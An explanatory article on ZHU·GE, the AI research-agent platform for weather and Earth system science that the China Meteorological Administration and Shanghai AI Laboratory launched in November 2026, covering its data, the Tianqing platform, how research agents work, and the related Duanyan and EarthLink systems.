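# ZHU·GE: China's AI platform for weather and Earth system research

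## What is ZHU·GE, and who built it?

ZHU·GE is an artificial intelligence platform for research on weather and the Earth system, meaning the interacting atmosphere, oceans, ice, land and life. The China Meteorological Administration (CMA), China's national weather service, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, led its development and launched it on 23 November 2026. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and the platform, according to its developers, plans the work, finds literature and data, writes and runs code, and analyses the results. ZHU·GE is a research agent, a language model connected to data and tools, and does not itself issue weather forecasts.

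### Launch and name

The launch took place at the 2026 Xiongan International Symposium on Meteorological Artificial Intelligence. Xiong'an is a planned city in Hebei province, south of Beijing. The CMA had already set up an institute for meteorological AI there with the Hebei government and the city's authorities. Qu (2026) profiled the institute in *雄安日记* for the state news agency Xinhua. The institute presented a forecasting model, Tongyun, at the same symposium.

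On the day of the launch, the CMA's head, Chen Zhenlin, also met Florian Pappenberger, the director of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), to review a list of joint work for 2026 to 2028. Yicai's notice of the meeting, *中国气象局与欧洲中期天气预报中心召开双边会议 深化数值天气预报、人工智能等领域合作* (2026), covers AI forecasting but does not mention ZHU·GE, so it gives no reason to think ECMWF has a part in the platform.

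ZHU·GE stands for "Zone-to-global Holistic Understanding by Generative Earth-system modeling". In *地球系统智能科研平台“ZHU·GE（诸葛）”推出*, the fullest account of the launch, Gao (2026) explains that the phrase describes a movement from the local to the global and from observed facts to scientific understanding. The Chinese name, 诸葛 (Zhuge), evokes Zhuge Liang, a third-century chancellor and strategist who calls up an east wind before a battle in the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*.

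### The two developers

The CMA runs China's national forecasts and builds much of the software behind them. Sun Ye (2025) reported in *China Unveils Earth System Forecasting Strategy for 2025–2035* that the CMA announced a ten-year strategy for Earth system forecasting in December 2025, aiming for a world-class and self-reliant forecasting system by 2035. A tool that speeds up Earth system research would serve that strategy, though Gao did not link the two.

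Shanghai AI Laboratory works on AI for science in general. On 17 July 2026 it released Duanyan, a platform meant to cover research in any field from hypothesis to experimental test. Yicai's *上海人工智能实验室发布新一代科学发现平台* (2026) describes Duanyan as an upgrade of a platform the laboratory had released a year earlier. CNR's *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲* (2026) summarises a speech in which the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, explained the reasoning on the day of Duanyan's release. In Zhou's view, AI mastered programming because the tasks have clear limits and a program either works or fails within seconds, whereas research is open-ended, most attempts fail, and results take a long time to assess. He therefore treats science more as the hardest remaining test for AI than as one of its many markets.

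How the two institutions split the work on ZHU·GE is less clear. Gao reported that they led it jointly and listed three tasks: connecting large amounts of weather data and atmospheric knowledge, reworking the research framework, and running trials in particular settings. Gao did not assign any of them to one partner. ZHU·GE is built on Tianqing, the CMA's data platform, and Duanyan·Lingtai, a research agent named as part of the laboratory's Duanyan family. The CMA therefore presumably contributed the data and meteorological knowledge, and the laboratory contributed the agent.

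### What the platform is for

The developers give ZHU·GE three kinds of work: studying the mechanisms behind natural phenomena, developing prediction methods, and building and improving scientific models. Hypothetical examples include investigating why summer rain in some region so often falls at night, testing whether spring snow cover on the Tibetan Plateau helps to predict summer rain further east, and improving a forecasting program by finding out why it starts afternoon thunderstorms too early and changing its code.

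The product in each case is an explanation, a method or a piece of software. Forecasters could later adopt it, but that would be a separate step for people at the weather service to take. The CMA already has several weather models, and ZHU·GE is easily mistaken for another because its name includes the phrase "Earth-system modeling."

### The basic concepts

**Earth system.** A downpour that does no harm on a gentle, dry slope can start a debris flow on a steep slope that is already sodden. The outcome depends on the soil, the terrain and what people have built below, as well as the rain. Sun Tao (2026) reported in *AI要读懂地球，不能只靠数据* that Cui Peng, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, traces the process from rainfall through seepage and soil failure to the path of the flow, and that Cui's team has extended the warning time to about two hours.

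Scientists disagree about what the Earth system includes. At the same forum, in October 2026, Liu Yansui of Henan University argued that Earth system science has usually treated people as an outside influence and should include them in the system. Li Xin, of the Institute of Tibetan Plateau Research, raised a difficulty that applies directly to platforms like ZHU·GE. A program could search for the best strategy in Go because the game's rules are fully known, but the Earth system has no such transparent rules, and no finite set of training data can cover everything it might do.

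**Numerical weather prediction** is forecasting by solving the equations of atmospheric physics on a computer. The program divides the atmosphere into boxes, gives each box its present temperature, pressure, wind and humidity, calculates the values a few minutes later, and repeats the step until it reaches the forecast day. The forecasts in phone weather apps are usually based on such calculations. The CMA's global system is CMA-GFS.

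An **AI weather model** is a neural network that learns from past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. It forecasts without solving the equations step by step. The Saturday rain symbol could also come from such a model without the phone's owner noticing. Forecasters often use both kinds together. When Tropical Cyclone Maila approached Papua New Guinea in April 2026, a Chinese early-warning platform showed projections of its path, winds and rainfall from CMA-GFS and from the CMA's AI model Fengqing, according to *Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?* (Liu, 2026).

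Fengqing covers the next 15 days, and a sister model, Fengshun, covers the following weeks and months. Tongyun, which debuted alongside ZHU·GE at the Xiong'an symposium, is a common base for this family of forecasting models. It learns how weather develops over periods from three hours to 15 days or more, and the specialised models draw on it as needed. Qu reported that the institute has used Tongyun since March to improve Fengshun. ZHU·GE, by contrast, helps scientists to do research.

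A **large language model**, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, learns from text and can then write, reason and produce code. The CMA has its own for weather services, Fenghe, which it released as open source in July 2026. Fenghe answers questions about the weather and gives users in China personalised forecasts and risk alerts, but it is not meant to carry out studies. Xinhua's *China launches global open-source initiative for AI weather model* (2026) reports that Fenghe was trained on 50 million tokens (the units of text a language model processes) of weather-service data. Developers usually train general language models on trillions of tokens, so the CMA probably adapted an existing model.

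A **research agent** is a language model connected to data, literature and tools so that it can work through a task in many steps. Given a one-line request, it can return a finished chart rather than advice on how to draw one. Chinese earthquake researchers have had a similar tool since the summer of 2026. People's Daily's *地震科研有了“智能助手”* (2026) describes an agent with more than 80 interfaces for processing data. When a user asks in one sentence for a set of emergency maps, it searches the official earthquake catalogues, does the calculations and produces a finished image in ten seconds. The developers of ZHU·GE claim that their agent handles a much longer series of steps, in which it also chooses how to approach the research and changes direction when results are disappointing.

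A **reanalysis** combines old observations with a physical model to rebuild past weather on a regular grid, filling the gaps between stations. It can estimate how warm it was on a particular day decades ago in a village with no weather station. The best-known example is ERA5, the fifth generation of ECMWF's global reanalysis, which Google lists in its catalogue of Earth data. Such datasets matter to research agents because they are complete, consistent and digital, so a program can search decades of weather with a few lines of code.

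### Who reported the launch

Most public information about ZHU·GE comes from one announcement. The financial news outlet Yicai published *地球系统智能科研平台“ZHU·GE”推出* (2026) at 11:43 on the morning of the launch. It credits CCTV News, part of the state broadcaster, which got its information from the CMA. Gao's article appeared that evening in *China Science Daily*, a newspaper under the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and matches the Yicai report almost word for word, including the figures, the list of tasks and the plans for wider access. CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, reported the news in English the same day in *China launches AI platform for Earth system research* (2026).

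Five days later, the technology site ITBear published a shortened version, *气象AI科研平台“诸葛”推出，汇集约10PB科学数据* (2026). ITBear presented the material as its own reporting, but the piece adds no facts to the first reports. Agreement among these outlets therefore confirms that the CMA made the announcement, but does not independently confirm that the platform works as the CMA described.

The morning and evening texts differ on one point of substance. Yicai called Tianqing a "meteorological big data cloud platform", while Gao called it an "Earth system data platform". A Chinese engineering paper, *基于气象的地球系统数据平台设计*, may explain the difference. It reports that the existing weather data cloud had reached its limits in storage, processing and support for AI, and presents a design for an Earth system data platform to overcome them. If Tianqing is going through that change, the two texts may use an older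 and a newer description of the same platform. This is a guess, since the paper's abstract does not name Tianqing.

### What the launch reports leave out

The largest omission is the language model, which neither Gao nor Yicai named. A research agent relies on its language model to plan, write code and interpret results, so the quality of its research can vary with the model even when the data and tools are the same. The obvious candidates are Intern-S2-Preview, a scientific model, and Agents-A1, an agent system, both of which Shanghai AI Laboratory released with Duanyan in July. But the launch reports do not connect either of them with ZHU·GE, and a platform of this kind can also switch models or use several.

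Gao and Yicai also did not cite a technical paper or give any test results. The reports mention trials but do not identify a research question the platform answered, state how long it took, or compare its answer with what a human scientist would have found. These omissions matter particularly for the claim about speed. Science and Technology Daily's *AI助手缩短科研“验证路”* (2026) notes that getting from a scientific question to its verification often takes months or longer. Gao wrote that ZHU·GE turns ideas into verifiable conclusions "quickly", but gave no figure for comparison.

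Other Chinese developers have disclosed specific results at a similar stage, but the launch reports on ZHU·GE contain nothing comparable. For the earthquake agent, People's Daily reported a measured accuracy of 98.5 per cent and said more than 500 specialists from over 140 organisations had applied to try it. When Duanyan came out, CNR described a protein-engineering project at Tsinghua University in which two rounds of work produced a variant that performed 77 per cent better than the best previously reported in *Nature*. Both performance figures come from news coverage that relies on the developers, and neither article explains the test in enough detail for an outsider to repeat it, but the claims are definite enough for another group to examine and dispute.

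Gao and Yicai also did not say what computing power the platform uses, how many scientists had used it before the launch, which steps a person must approve, or who is responsible for a conclusion that turns out to be wrong. ITBear's article of 28 November did not cover these points either. They matter because the system writes and runs its own code on a national weather service's data.

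## What data, literature and tools does it have?

Gao reported that ZHU·GE launched with about 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of public scientific data, a first petabyte of data authorised by the CMA, and about 2 million literature records. It also had more than 5,000 code tools and over ten general research skills, which are packaged procedures that the agent can call. The CMA is still connecting more of its data, so its share of the total should grow.

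### How much data is that?

Much weather data comes as fields. A field gives the value of one variable, such as air temperature near the ground, at every point of a grid at one moment. For example, a global grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 kilometres at the equator, has 721 rows and 1,440 columns, for a total of 1,038,240 points. At four bytes a point, one field takes up about 4.2 megabytes. Hourly fields of one variable take up about 36 gigabytes a year, so a petabyte can hold roughly 27,000 years of them.

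Real archives fill the space much faster because scientists need many variables at many heights. Five variables at 37 heights take 185 times as much room, so the petabyte holds about 150 years. Halving the distance between grid points quadruples the volume. Ten petabytes could still hold several large reanalyses, with room left for satellite images. With that much data in one place, an agent can test an idea about snow and summer rain on every year since the 1980s without weeks of downloading first.

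The CMA's petabyte would hold only about 1,000 days of its incoming observations and products, at the rate of about one terabyte a day given in *全国综合气象信息共享平台建设* (2018), a paper on an earlier CMA data system. The rate has probably risen since. The authorised data must therefore be either a few years of nearly everything or a selection from a longer period. Gao and Yicai gave only totals, without naming a dataset, the years it covers, or the shares that come from stations, radars and satellites.

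It is also unclear which data count as "public" and which as "authorised". The CMA has given away 106 types of data and products since 2001, according to a CMA (2026) notice, and 16 more from April, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *The 7th Catalogue of Global Open Data unveiled* (2026). Some of the 10 petabytes of public data may therefore be Chinese weather data too.

### Literature, code tools and skills

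An agent can use the literature to find out whether somebody has already tested an idea, which data they used and what mechanism they proposed. A "record" may contain only a title, authors and an abstract. An abstract usually gives the finding but leaves out details needed to repeat the study, such as which stations the scientists excluded. Two million abstracts of two kilobytes each would fill four gigabytes, about as much as 40 days of the hourly temperature fields in the illustration above. Gao and Yicai did not say whether the records include full texts, which languages they cover, or what licences apply. Licences matter because a subscription that lets people read a journal does not always allow a machine to copy and process it.

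A code tool is a program for one job, such as reading a radar file, moving data from one grid to another, or calculating a trend and its margin of error. An agent can write such programs itself, but using a tested one saves time and avoids common mistakes. For example, some datasets number longitude from 0 to 360 degrees and others from −180 to 180, and a program that doesn't convert between them can lose the data for half the globe. It is not public how many of the 5,000 tools have been tested.

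A research skill covers a longer job. A skill for reviewing literature, for example, might tell the agent how to choose search terms, remove duplicates and record where studies disagree. The launch reports call the skills "general", which suggests that they apply to any science and came with Duanyan·Lingtai, the research agent, rather than from the CMA. This is an inference, because neither report names any of the skills.

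Gao also wrote that the platform calls on "model resources", but the inventory does not count or name any models. This omission matters because a weather model would let an agent test for causes. For example, if an agent found in the data that snowy springs tend to precede wet summers, it could use a model to rerun the same summer without the snow and see whether the rain changes. That would be much better evidence of a cause than the pattern in the data. It is unknown whether ZHU·GE can run CMA-GFS or Fengqing for such an experiment.

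### Tianqing, the data platform underneath

Before Tianqing, the satellite centre, the forecasters' workstation system and the climate service had each built a separate data store, and most provinces kept small databases of their own, according to the 2018 paper. *Design and Application of Algorithm Intensive Environment for CMA Big Data* (Huo, He and colleagues, 2024) explains that the CMA therefore paid to store the same data several times, and that the copies differed when one was updated late. In 2020 the CMA proposed a "cloud+end" arrangement. Tianqing is the cloud, a common platform for data and processing, and forecasters' systems are the ends that draw on it.

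By 2025 China's weather observing network had 10 Fengyun satellites, 842 weather radars and more than 100,000 ground stations, according to Huanqiu's *这两个天气预报数据里,有岁月静好的“密码”* (2026). The automatic stations were 9.8 kilometres apart on average.

**Quality control.** Before relying on a reading, weather services generally check whether the value is possible for the place and season, whether it jumped implausibly since the last reading, and whether it is consistent with readings from nearby stations. If one thermometer shows 45 degrees while nearby ones show 30, the service flags the reading so that later users can leave it out.

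**Storage.** A common archive helps with raw radar data, which come in complex formats and which weather offices long kept offline, where no program could search them. *基于天擎的天气雷达基数据显示分析系统* (2024) describes how engineers in the north-western province of Gansu moved their radar records onto the provincial platform. They also wrote software that reads the format of every type of radar in the Chinese network. Users there can now look up and mark past storms in a web browser.

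Programs get data from Tianqing through an interface, a fixed form of request that specifies the variable, place and time. *基于大数据云平台的天山气象APP设计与应用* (Tao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a phone app in Xinjiang that uses such interfaces to fetch station readings, radar images and warnings within milliseconds.

Long series of gridded data are harder to deliver. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *长时间序列格点数据管理平台的设计与实践*, found them too large to copy or send as whole files. Their system at the CMA's forecasting centre extracts only the variables, region and period that a user requests. In the illustration above, a five-degree by five-degree box contains 441 grid points, so extracting it reduces a year of hourly temperatures from 36 gigabytes to about 15 megabytes. An agent that tries dozens of ideas in a day would need a similar system.

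Tianqing also runs programs. Huo and colleagues describe a shared library of algorithms, a scheduler that controls when each one runs, and a monitoring system called Tianjing that raises an alarm if something fails. Between its start in 2021 and their 2024 paper, 202 operational systems across the country began using this processing pipeline. Some of ZHU·GE's code tools may come from the same library, although neither launch report mentions it.

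### Why the CMA is rebuilding it

English abbreviations support the guess that the launch reports used an older and a newer name for Tianqing. Gansu's engineers abbreviate the weather data cloud as CMADaaS, and the design paper for the Earth system data platform calls the new system CMAEDaaS, where the added "E" presumably stands for "Earth".

According to the design paper, the older cloud, Tianqing, fell short because data about the oceans, land and ice as well as the air were growing very fast, in many formats and at many scales. Its weak support for AI makes sense given its purpose. Forecasters mostly want the latest readings quickly, and an operational program repeats the same calculation every hour. Training a neural network, however, requires reading decades of data many times, and a research agent writes a new program for each question, so its work can't be scheduled in advance.

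In a test version of Tianqing running on Chinese-made Hygon processors and the Kylin operating system, the part that launches users' scheduled algorithms was too slow to meet their deadlines. *气象大数据云平台仿真环境容器调度性能优化研究* (2024) traces the delay to the operating system's kernel, and the engineers fixed it by changing the settings.

The new design adds ways to gather data from all parts of the Earth system, larger storage and new sharing services. It also splits the software into components that can run separately, so in principle operators can give one heavy job more computers without slowing down the rest. The design paper reports that a working installation met its performance requirements. But in June 2026 a CMA official, Shen Lifeng, said that the administration was still speeding up construction of the platform (Zhou Yifei, 2026, *中国气象局：正积极推进地球系统数据国际交换中心建设*). ZHU·GE may therefore have been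 launched while engineers were still extending the platform it relies on.

Others besides the CMA have this problem. *Foundation models in Earth system science* (Su, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reviews the use of large AI models in six branches of the field and lists an "AI-ready Earth data dilemma" among their shared difficulties. There is plenty of data, but a program can use much less of it without somebody first sorting out formats, units and gaps.

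### Why the CMA's own records are valuable

Another petabyte of public data may add little, because many public datasets are different treatments of the same observations. The CMA's original records can contain information that the public datasets lack. In central China, one box of a quarter-degree grid covers about 650 square kilometres, enough for six or seven automatic stations at the average spacing. If a cloudburst floods the area around one station and misses the others, the station records show it clearly, but the gridded data show moderate rain across the whole box.

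Providers may also deliberately alter data before releasing them to outside users. *基于CIMISS地面资料在气象服务中的应用* describes a service for industries such as transport, whose engineers protected sensitive observations by replacing data from non-public national stations and shifting other values by random amounts. A road manager may never notice, but a scientist comparing two neighbouring valleys could mistake the shifts for a real difference in climate.

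Some research needs original observations rather than a reanalysis. The CMA's Fengyuan model, for example, works directly from observations, Qu reported, so a scientist could not use a reanalysis to improve it. Such data are hard to get. When the CMA's partners opened a trial of AI forecasting models in June 2026, *第二届AI气象预报模型示范计划在雄安启动* (Zhao, 2026) listed access to core weather data among the main obstacles in the field. The CMA has since started to offer 33 kinds of detailed data through a controlled service, and more than 85 per cent of them had never been available externally, according to Yicai's *中国气象局发布两项重大成果* (2026).

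The authorised petabyte may therefore be the most useful part of the inventory. Its usefulness depends on whether it holds original readings or processed products, which Gao did not specify.

### What can go wrong in the records

Original records are also harder to use, because they preserve every change in how people measured the weather.

Moving a weather station can change its temperature readings enough to hide decades of warming. Air typically cools by about 0.65°C for every 100 metres of height, so a station moved 200 metres uphill gives readings about 1.3°C lower. Moving a station from a city to the countryside has a similar effect. Climatologists look for a sudden change that neighbouring stations do not share, then check the station's history for a move on that date. An agent would need those histories as well as the temperatures, but the launch reports do not mention them.

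China's weather network went from manual to automatic observation and came to rely more on remote sensing, according to *中国气象局综合气象观测业务运行信息化平台的设计与业务化运行* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2023). If many stations change their instruments in the same few years, their records all show the same step, so comparing neighbouring stations no longer reveals it. The growth of the network can also mislead. The paper reports more than 80,000 stations, compared with over 100,000 ground stations by 2025. More gauges will record more extreme downpours even if the rain itself has not changed.

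**Gaps.** Archives often mark a missing reading with an impossible number such as 9999. Averaging one 9999 with 29 days at 20 degrees gives a monthly mean of about 353 degrees, an obvious error. A failed rain gauge recorded as zero rainfall is much harder to spot. Gauges are also more likely to fail in violent storms, so the missing readings tend to be the ones most needed for studying floods. Quality control can make this worse by rejecting a reading from a real cloudburst because no neighbouring station recorded it.

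**Reanalysis mistaken for observation.** A reanalysis and a grid of measured values can look the same to a program, with the same variable names and units and no gaps. But where observations are sparse, as on much of the Tibetan Plateau, the reanalysis depends heavily on its physical model. Rainfall in ERA5 comes mainly from the model's short forecasts rather than from gauges. If a scientist asks why summer rain in some region falls at night, and the agent uses a reanalysis whose model starts storms at the wrong hour, it could produce a careful, well-referenced explanation for a pattern that is really a model error. Rain gauge data would show the mistake, provided the agent has it and can identify which files contain it.

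## How does it get from a question to a result?

The launch reports, which describe the process in one sentence, say ZHU·GE starts with a scientist's goal and works through literature and data, a research plan, programs and experiments to an analysis. Gao says it also adjusts its direction in response to feedback. Scientists follow much the same steps by hand, and Science and Technology Daily presented the platform as an assistant for that work.

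An "experiment" in ZHU·GE probably means a calculation, such as comparing years with heavy and light snow in old records or rerunning a summer in a model without the snow.

Neither Gao nor Yicai described the software behind these steps. But research agents in general work in similar ways, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has disclosed more about two related systems: Duanyan, its general platform for scientific discovery, and EarthLink, an agent for climate research.

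### How a research agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. It can't open a file or run a program. In an agent, ordinary software reads the model's output. When the output contains a request in an agreed format, such as the name of a tool with a region and some dates, the software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds in a long study.

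The model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so most of the data never passes through it. An agent usually keeps a large dataset in a file and gives the model a short description, such as the variable names, the units and the first few values. The model can then write a program to process the file, but it may miss something odd in the middle that a person scrolling through a chart might notice.

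Suppose a scientist asks whether spring snow cover on the Tibetan Plateau helps to predict summer rain further east.

**Retrieval.** The agent first looks for earlier work. Search software turns each abstract in the library into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It does the same with the question and returns the closest matches. A search for "snow cover" can therefore find papers on "snow depth", or papers in Chinese on 积雪, which a simple keyword search would miss. But a close match only means that the text is about a similar subject, so a weak paper on plateau snow may rank above a strong one showing that soil moisture explains the same rain. If the search misses something, the model relies on what it learned in training and may cite a paper that does not exist.

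**Splitting the task.** Next, the model lists smaller jobs: choose a snow dataset and a rain dataset, match the years, average each over its region, and test whether snowy springs precede wet summers. The two averages can run at the same time, but the comparison needs both results. In the plan, the model also settles details the scientist left open. "Spring" could mean April or March to May, and "further east" could mean the Yangtze valley or half of China. A student would probably ask which was meant, but an agent may choose without asking, and its choice can determine whether it finds a link.

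The agent then calls its tools to get the data. Each tool requires inputs in a fixed format, but a correctly formatted request can still be wrong. For example, many weather datasets use Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is eight hours behind Beijing. In a study of night-time rain, an agent that mistook UTC for Beijing time would place a 2 a.m. peak at 6 p.m. the previous day, and the tool would return the data without an error message.

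**Running code and reading errors.** When a program stops with an error, the software passes the message back to the model, which changes the code and tries again. For example, a program might stop because it cannot compare 45 snow values, covering 1980 to 2024, with 44 rain values that start in 1981. The correct repair is to drop the snow value for 1980. Dropping the last snow value would also remove the error, but the program would then pair each spring's snow with the next year's summer rain. An agent that checks only for errors would continue with this meaningless result.

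**Deciding whether to continue.** Under the simplest rules, the agent stops when the plan is complete, the outputs pass a set of checks, or it reaches its time or token limit. A disappointing result is harder to handle. If snow and rain show almost no connection, the code may contain a mistake, the data may be poor, or the idea may be false. The agent would need to fix the code in the first case, find another dataset in the second, and give up the idea in the third.

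An agent can also change the question, for instance by looking only at snow on the western plateau. Scientists do this too, but an agent can try 50 variations in an afternoon, and one of them may look convincing by chance. Readers of the final result therefore need to know about all the variations the agent tried.

Gao's phrase about adjusting direction in response to feedback could mean anything from correcting a date to abandoning a hypothesis. It also doesn't specify whether the feedback comes from the program's output, another agent or the scientist.

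### Duanyan, the laboratory's general platform

Fu Xujun, who heads the laboratory's research products department, told Xinhua that Duanyan connected more of the research process than its 2025 predecessor, went deeper into particular disciplines, and improved data security and transparency. When it was released in July 2026, Duanyan concentrated on the life sciences and materials science, with other fields to follow, so weather was not among its first specialities. ZHU·GE came four months later.

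Most language models store facts and reasoning habits in the same network. To update a fact, developers have to retrain the model or include the correction in its input. Duanyan's architecture, called Mobius, separates the two. CNR compares the stored knowledge to an encyclopaedia that the whole system shares, and the reasoning to experts that it calls on when needed. In principle, developers could then add new findings about monsoon rain without changing how the system plans a study. CNR does not explain whether the "encyclopaedia" is a searchable database or a separate part of the network, so it is unclear how easily anyone could inspect or correct an entry.

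Duanyan also links calculations with laboratory tests, which biologists call dry and wet experiments. Xinhua describes the cycle for improving a protein. A scientist sets a target, several AI models propose changes, and a calculation screens the proposals. Robots and other automated equipment test the proposals that pass, and the system uses the results to design the next round.

The screening step is necessary because the number of possible variants grows quickly with each additional change. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 variants that differ in one position, since each position could hold any of 19 alternatives, and about 16 million that differ in two. No laboratory can make and test them all, so what the scientists find depends largely on the quality of the model's suggestions.

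The protein from Zhang Shuyi's group at Tsinghua University, which beat the previous best by 77 per cent, performed 50 times better than the natural protein, according to CNR. The previous best must already have been about 28 times better, so most of the improvement over the natural protein came before Duanyan. The key mutation was in a part of the protein that scientists had regarded as non-functional, so a person choosing positions by hand might have skipped it.

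CNR does not name the protein or say how many variants the group tested in the two rounds. It also does not compare Duanyan with another design method given the same number of tests. The result may be a real success, but without these details it is unclear how much the platform contributed.

It is also limited evidence about weather research. A laboratory can make a new protein and measure it, perhaps within days. A scientist with a new idea about monsoon rain has to test it on records that others have already searched many times, run a model that may contain the error under study, or wait for more summers. Zhou Bowen (2026), the laboratory's director, said in *“AGI4S六问”之再思考*, a speech on 12 September, that useful feedback in research is scarce and sometimes misleading. His example was peer review, in which one conference can reject a paper that wins the best-paper award at the next.

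CNR lists three safeguards: a record of the data throughout the process, cross-checking by several agents, and computation that stays on local machines where possible.

A record lets a scientist trace a number in the final report back to the file and program that produced it. For the snow study, it would show which years went into each average, so a careful reader could find the shifted summers.

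Xinhua describes an independent reviewer agent that cross-checks citations, calculations and outputs, mainly to catch invented material. Neither article explains the reviewer's design, so it is unclear how independent it is. If it uses the same language model as the agent it checks, both may misread a question in the same way. Recalculating the answer from the raw data would be a stronger check than reading the report and judging whether it sounds right.

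Local computation keeps sensitive data on an institution's own computers. This would suit the CMA, which restricts access to many of its records. But computation is local only "where possible", and even a short request to an outside model could reveal some of the data.

The laboratory announced a broad upgrade of Duanyan at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai in September 2026. The most detailed account is an article by ITBear, which gives its source only as "the internet", so it is weak evidence for the finer points. According to the article, the upgraded platform can support months-long projects rather than single computing tasks. It automatically links literature, data, code and experimental records into a chain of evidence for each conclusion. The reviewer agent now checks work on seven dimensions, which the article does not name, and gives it a quality rating. The platform also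 keeps the main settings and logs so that someone can repeat a study under the same conditions.

ITBear reports that the system breaks research into several hundred standard actions and labels each with a time, an operator and a device. In one study of the Earth and its weather, this reportedly cut the time to find a fault in the data from weeks to hours. The article names neither the study nor the fault. The claim is plausible, though, because a scientist who can see when a value first changed does not have to rerun every earlier step.

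The upgrade also connects the platform to large research facilities, such as X-ray and neutron sources, so it can send a proposed experiment to a suitable one. If the results are poor, it can try again. In ITBear's example, a system for delivering drugs in tiny fat particles proved too unstable in the first test, so the platform changed the recipe and scheduled another experiment.

**Learning from failure.** Published papers mostly report what worked, so scientists often repeat each other's failures. Zhou wants Duanyan to keep the failures too. In his account, the platform records the setting of a task, each action, the change that followed, and any correction or expert judgement, in a form AI systems can learn from. Such a record might show a weather agent that another team had already tested western plateau snow and found nothing. It would also need to show why the test failed, because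 otherwise a coding error could discourage everybody from pursuing a good idea.

Zhou's main example was a project with Wuhan University on using electricity to make chemicals. The researchers faced nearly 2 million combinations of process conditions, and Zhou said that Duanyan shortened development from 5–10 years to 1–2. He was more cautious about research in general, and expects that AI will need two or three further jumps in ability before it can properly assist scientists at the frontier.

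### What is Duanyan·Lingtai?

The launch reports describe Duanyan·Lingtai only as a "research agent", and little else about it is public. CNR's and Xinhua's articles on the July release do not mention it, nor does ITBear's article on the September upgrade.

In the name, *duanyan* is a prized kind of inkstone. Lingtai was an imperial observatory in Luoyang during the Eastern Han dynasty, and the word is also a literary term for the mind. The name would suit an agent for studying the sky and one for reasoning about any subject equally well.

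The original agent seems more likely to have been a general one, because the developers reworked the research framework and connected knowledge about the atmosphere. If so, ZHU·GE may have inherited the reviewer agent and the detailed logs from Duanyan, though the launch reports do not confirm that it has either. Duanyan's links to laboratory robots would be of little use for most weather research, so the developers may have left them out or connected the agent to weather models instead.

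### EarthLink, a documented example

Much more is known about EarthLink, which Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented as an assistant for climate scientists. Most of the team worked at Shanghai AI Laboratory or nearby universities, but one member, Yaqiang Wang, was at the Chinese Academy of Meteorological Sciences, the CMA's research academy. So people from the laboratory and the academy were working together on a research agent more than a year before ZHU·GE. But the launch reports do not mention EarthLink or suggest that ZHU·GE uses its code.

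EarthLink consists of several agents, each with its own instructions and tools. The 2025 version used two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China, and much stronger models have appeared since, so ZHU·GE probably uses different models. EarthLink's design still shows which decisions the developers gave to a language model and where they expected a scientist to step in.

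**Planning.** A user types a question or uploads a scientific paper. EarthLink summarises what the user wants and searches its knowledge library for plans that worked on similar questions. It looks up definitions and methods on the web and checks its catalogue for available data. It then writes several plans at once, with some randomness so that they differ. Experts can review and edit them, and if more than one plan remains, another agent combines them into one. The final plan lists the datasets, the preparation they need, the calculations and the charts.

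Writing several plans makes EarthLink less likely to overlook a good method. But combining them could hide disagreements that the scientist would learn from, such as two different definitions of a heatwave.

**Coding.** One agent prepares the data with ESMValTool, an established open-source package for evaluating climate models. It puts the datasets on a common grid, converts their units and selects the region and period. A coding agent then searches a library of templates for similar calculations and writes a program.

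If the program fails, the coding agent receives the error and tries to repair it. Once the program runs, one agent checks the scientific accuracy of the data, and another checks whether the charts are clear and informative. If either finds a problem, the coding agent revises its work. These checks are a better test than whether the program finishes, but their value depends on the knowledge available to the checking agents. If the plan uses an unsuitable method, a program that follows it perfectly may still pass.

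The coding agent can also go beyond its templates. To study El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, EarthLink wrote its own analysis and correctly found that the cycle takes two to seven years. In another test, to narrow the range of future temperatures for several cities, it derived a formula from the literature and turned it into code. Guo and colleagues found that this code closely matched the experts' own programs.

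**Analysis.** After the calculations, an agent that can interpret images describes each chart separately, and another combines the descriptions into a report. Flaws in the charts can therefore lead to errors in the report. If a map's colour scale stops at three degrees, a region that warmed by six looks the same as one that warmed by three, and an agent that relies on the picture may describe their warming as equal.

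EarthLink can also write about what the results might mean for society. A "chair" agent creates ten specialist agents and collects their opinions. One acting as an agricultural scientist might list a longer growing season as a benefit, while one acting as an environmental scientist might warn about water shortages. Guo and colleagues describe this part as illustrative. The specialists interpret the climate results with general and retrieved knowledge and do not run models of crops or rivers.

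**Learning from users.** EarthLink improves mainly by adding material to its libraries. If a scientist confirms that a program for measuring ocean heat is correct, EarthLink can store it and use it as a template when someone asks a similar question. *Earth Science Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of AI in the field, treats this accumulation of experience as an important difference between EarthLink and software that only calls tools in a fixed order.

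Guo and colleagues are not entirely clear about what enters the libraries. They write in their overview that every successful task goes back in, together with its question, code and result, but in the methods they write that EarthLink can store code after experts have validated it. If "successful" only means that the program ran and passed the automatic checks, the faulty snow program could become a template, and later studies would repeat its error. Those studies would then agree with one another, which could make the error look like a robust finding.

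The data library held more than 1.5 petabytes in the 2025 version, including simulations from more than 70 climate models. *A Self-Evolving AI Agent System Accelerating the Understanding of Climate Change*, another description of the system, reports more than 5 petabytes, so the library has probably grown.

Guo and colleagues encourage scientists to supervise the plan, and EarthLink shows them all its intermediate programs and results. They write that EarthLink can combine known methods in new ways but can't develop new physical theories. They warn about "plausibly wrong" outputs, where a program runs without errors but gives an incorrect result because the agent slightly misunderstood the request. They therefore think an expert has to make the final judgement. The launch reports on ZHU·GE emphasize autonomy more, but they don't rule out similar supervision.

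### A worked example: warming from doubled carbon dioxide

One of the questions Guo and colleagues used to test EarthLink was how much the Earth would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Climate scientists call this warming equilibrium climate sensitivity. The standard calculation is short enough to follow step by step. The figures here are illustrative and do not come from EarthLink.

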